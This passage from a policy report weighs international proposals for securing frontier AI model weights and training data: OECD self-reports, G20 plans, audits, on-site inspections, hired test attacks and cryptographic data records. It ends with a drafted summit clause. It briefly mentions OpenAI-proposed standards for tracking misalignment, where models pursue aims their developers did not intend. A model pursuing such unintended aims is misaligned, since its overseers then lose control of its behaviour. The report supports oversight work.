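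The questionnaire has seven sections, and the one on risk management covers most of the code's provisions on security and data. Companies explain how they limit access to unreleased weights, where they store weights and datasets, how they handle vulnerabilities, how often they review their defences, and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. On data, they describe how they maintain quality, reduce harmful bias, protect privacy and respect copyright. A later section covers incidents.

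In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first round of responses. Large technology companies described more developed methods than smaller organisations did, especially for risks to society as a whole. Only a few big companies reported using technical tools to mark content as AI-made. The analysis helps show what developers consider normal practice. Small companies can also copy good answers, which may improve security more than a ranking would.

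Each company supplies all the evidence about itself, and the OECD publishes the answers without testing the defences they describe, so these reports do not verify compliance. The wording of a question can also hide a change in a company's security standards. In May 2025, a month after the first reports came out, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders covered by its ASL-3 standard. It could have truthfully answered "yes" both before and after the change when asked whether it had an insider-threat programme.

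A public report still has some legal force, because a company that lies in one may break consumer-protection or securities law. The OECD could therefore ask for specific claims that can be checked, such as the date of the last simulated attack by outside testers and the class of attacker they imitated. A statement like "We apply strong access controls" is too vague to prove wrong.

### Proposals for common standards

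*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) went further than the G7 by proposing an international body that could check compliance. Finland and Norway launched the call on 21 September 2026, and it lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models pass certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could take a promise through all four steps, but the leaders commit only to asking others to explore it, and they do not mention model weights or training data.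 Neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed at launch.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the UK's presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He has proposed four guardrails: people can direct AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. Protecting model weights would fit under the last guardrail, though Burnham did not mention it. None of the four covers training data.

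The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of the proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. It is building on a commitment Burnham made at the UN on 22 September. The Institute describes this as a commitment to work towards standards that ensure the most capable systems "are developed securely and with appropriate transparency". The phrase "developed securely" comes closer to covering the security of model weights than anything in the four guardrails.

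According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison has merit. Under Brown, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board. The Board cannot make law, but its members agree to let each other review how they apply its standards. A similar arrangement for AI would clearly improve on self-reporting. However, Brown was working after a crash that had already cost every member a great deal of money.

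The United States is the most obvious obstacle to an agreement. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that a White House official had said Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the British plan needs both the United States and China on board. An agreement may still be possible, because a technical standard does not require a new body. The AI Security Institute says it already works with its American counterpart on these problems, and the Trump administration has kept that counterpart running.

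Burnham would also be asking other governments to accept checks that his own cannot impose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, identifies ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of a legal power to get access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The government will seek an international agreement before it introduces AI legislation of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A cyber security bill that the government has promised to pass would help a little by covering data centres and requiring serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours.

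Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) has the most practical ideas on how governments could accept each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. Governments would first agree on compatible test specifications, what counts as evidence and the qualifications evaluators need. The ten government institutes in the international testing network have started on this, completing a first guide to evaluation in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For incidents, Microsoft wants countries to use common information fields, name national contact points, set up secure channels and practise together.

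Microsoft would also require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It would have to submit to this testing itself, but a single test accepted in many countries would save a company of its size a lot of money. It also wants governments to build on existing industry practices, which favours the companies that developed them.

The framework's executive summary mentions neither weight security nor training data, but one proposal could limit the damage if a model were stolen. It would require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who want frontier-scale amounts of it and to look for signs of serious misuse. A thief would need many chips to run a large model for many users, and might have to explain where the model came from when renting them. A state with its own data centres would not need to rent chips, so it would avoid these checks.

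Some developers would prefer to run the checks through their own body. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but differed on the US government's role. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies were planning such an authority by late September. Their model is FINRA, the private body that examines and fines American stockbrokers and writes rules for them.

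FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers to join it and a government agency supervises it. If an AI authority had neither mandatory membership nor government supervision, a company that disliked its findings could leave and carry on as before. OpenAI has also proposed international standards, but these are for tracking misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

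### Checking a promise without exposing secrets

Giving an inspector access to a developer's systems increases the risk that data will be stolen. Methods for checking compliance differ in how much the inspector needs to see, and none is enough on its own.

An accredited auditor reads policies, samples logs and interviews staff, then issues a certificate or a report. A national accreditation body first confirms that the auditor is competent and independent. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, and only the result needs to be public, so the company does not have to disclose its secrets to anyone else. An audit can show that the company followed its rules in the sampled cases, but it will miss an attack that the rules do not anticipate. An auditor that depends on the company for next year's fee also has a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce this problem by choosing the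 auditor and billing the company.

In a **controlled on-site inspection**, inspectors use the company's own machines and take away only an agreed form. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for such visits, called managed access, let the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, while inspectors choose some of the rooms at random. At an AI developer, inspectors could test the limit on outgoing data without accessing the model weights. They would place a terabyte of random numbers on the protected network that holds the weights and try to send it out. If the company claims that its limit is 100 kilobytes a second and that an alarm sounds after one gigabyte, the alarm should sound in a little under three hours.

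A test like this shows that a defence works at one place on one day, but it can't rule out a second copy of the weights at an undeclared site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would extend checks beyond a single day by placing independent examiners inside AI companies permanently, as the US government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. Federal agencies would publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level, and the examiners would work from it. Resident examiners would notice if a company relaxed its rules after an audit. They would also learn a great deal about the company, so a foreign government's examiners would be much harder to accept than domestic ones.

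In a test attack, a hired team that the parties have agreed on imitates a named class of attacker and tries to reach the model weights, or preferably a dummy file stored in the same way. There is a precedent in European financial regulation. Since January 2025, the EU has required its most important financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years, and authorities in other member states can recognise the result. A common standard for protecting weights would need the same combination of realistic testing and recognition by other countries.

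A successful test attack shows that a company has a weakness, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is secure. If a test team has a 20% chance of getting in, the company will pass four times out of five. A hostile state with the same chance on each of ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Test teams also can't bribe employees or threaten their families, as spies might. Testing can also harm outsiders. Before its August incident, the AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. An agreed test team would need rules about which systems and AI tools it may use.

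**Cryptographic records of training data.** A developer can commit to a record of its training data without publishing the data. It runs each document through a program that produces a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating the process until one fingerprint represents the whole collection. The developer publishes this fingerprint, with a date, before training starts. If it later adds, removes or edits a document, the collection's fingerprint will no longer match the published one.

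Pairing the fingerprints of a billion documents takes about 30 rounds. To show that one document was in the collection, the developer needs to reveal only that document's fingerprint and about 30 others, roughly one kilobyte in total. Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron 2, could confirm to the novelist this way that her book was in its private collection without revealing any other title. If Larkfield had sorted the fingerprints, it could also show that her file was absent by revealing the two adjacent fingerprints that its fingerprint would fall between.

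The novelist should still be cautious about a "no". The collection might contain her book in a file with a changed page header, which would give it a different fingerprint. Larkfield might also have trained on a second collection that it left out of the record. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to detect such omissions. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and a checker repeats parts of the training from those copies, using the recorded data, to see whether the results match. If Larkfield had cheated in one of 100 parts and the checker repeated ten at random, the chance of catching it would be 10%. Repeating more parts would take more computing power. The checker would also have to handle both the data and the weights, so the work would have to take place at a secure site.

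Even a perfect record would show only what Larkfield used, and a court would still have to decide whether Larkfield had the right to use it. For weights, a yearly audit combined with a test attack is probably most useful, since the auditor can find bad habits that the attackers did not exploit.

### Rewriting a summit sentence

The Paris Call begins with a sentence that a government could hardly break. In the copy published by the Élysée, the signers say that they all want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and that they are jointly responsible for building it that way. A clause about the word "secure" that answers all six questions could read as follows:

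> By 31 December 2027, each government that endorses this text will require every developer on its territory to protect the weights of any unreleased model that a government institute has found capable of substantially helping with cyber or biological attacks. The protection must stop the attackers listed in the annex for security level 3. Each year, an accredited auditor chosen by the government will inspect the defences and attack them. The government will publish the result once the developer has repaired any weakness, and in any case within 90 days. A developer that fails may not train a more capable model until it passes. The host will remove any government that misses this deadline for introducing the requirement from the list of endorsers.

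The clause would still be a political promise, so no court could enforce it between governments. But anyone could check whether a government had passed the rule by the end of 2027, and each developer's result would be public. Level 3 is a modest choice because it doesn't require protection against the leading state-backed groups. The annex would be the hardest part, because someone would have to turn RAND's description of level 3 into tests, with sample sizes and rules for the attackers.

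The United States would probably object first. It has said that it totally rejects global governance of AI, and under this clause other governments would decide what American developers must do before training their next model. The clause needs no new international body, which removes one American objection, but Washington would see a ban on training as helping China.

China might find the requirement easy to meet, because several of its leading developers publish their weights and would have to protect each model only until release. It would be much less willing to admit foreign auditors. The clause allows each government to choose its own auditor, so China could appoint a Chinese one, and the United States could then distrust the result. The clause does not solve that problem, but joint test teams might if the two governments trusted each other enough to form them.

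France would worry about Mistral, which would lose more from a halt in training than a company already in the lead. India has little reason to oppose a rule that would affect few of its own companies, but it might fear that developers would keep their best models out of Indian data centres to avoid paying to secure another site. The UK would probably support the clause and then need a new law to comply with it.

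Anthropic would have to protect against the insiders that its ASL-3 standard excludes, and again accept the kind of pause it gave up in February 2026. Google would have to raise its framework's recommendation, which is only level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks. Meta declined the EU code because of legal uncertainty and could object to a still unwritten annex for the same reason. Smaller developers would object, with some justification, to the cost of a yearly attack test, although the clause would apply only if they built a dangerous model.

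To get signatures, negotiators would probably drop the ban on training. A developer that failed a compliance check would then face only the weak penalty of publicity, but its customers, insurers and government would at least know about the failure.
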